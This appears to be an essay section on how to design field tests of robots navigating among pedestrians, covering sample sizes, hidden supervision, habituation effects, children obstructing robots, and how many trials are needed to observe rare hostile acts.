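A field test needs a baseline without the robot. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* included one, with three runs in each condition and people walking at normal and faster speeds. In a public place, researchers can't send the same stranger through twice, so they have to compare groups. If crossing times have a standard deviation of three seconds, they would need about 565 people with the robot and as many without it for the usual 80% chance of detecting an average delay of half a second. Switching between robot and no robot every half hour would keep the groups similar. They couldn't calculate each person's delay, but they could compare the slowest tenth of each group.

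The robot should also appear to be alone, because people may behave better when its supervisors are nearby. This conflicts with safety, because the protections Francis and colleagues ask for include a monitor who can stop the robot, as well as an automatic safety layer. The monitor could carry a remote stop button and watch from a window or a café table. Their guidelines already recommend that, when a person drives the robot, the driver should ideally not affect how people respond to it.

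People learn from repeated exposure to a robot. Francis and colleagues warn that someone will behave differently around a robot on the hundredth meeting than on the tenth. They also describe robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep clear. A test with only newcomers could make a robot look worse than it would around people who are used to it. A field test should therefore start on the robot's first day at a site, run for months and report the same measures each week.

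Children need to be present, since they committed all the abuse that researchers recorded in the Osaka mall. They are more common in a shopping centre at the weekend than on a campus on a working day. Actors can only partly replace them. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) includes a scenario in which a "curious person" follows the robot and gets in its way. This can show how the robot responds to being blocked, but not how often people will block it. PopNavShift can't show either, because its personas' six possible actions didn't include approaching or blocking the robot.

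Finally, researchers should count obstruction by people separately from other delays. Francis and colleagues want tests to cover "erratic, non-cooperative humans" and find that few benchmarks do this well, but their recommended measures don't include obstruction. A robot that a child blocked for a minute would be recorded only as stalled or late, like one that froze in a crowd. Their one measure of how long other people take covers only those who cooperate.

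Counting rare events also takes far more trips than measuring delay. Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 trials as a rule of thumb for real robots. At the rate reported in Pittsburgh, about one hostile act every 110 trips, a test of 30 trips would have a 76% chance of including none. Researchers would need about 330 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
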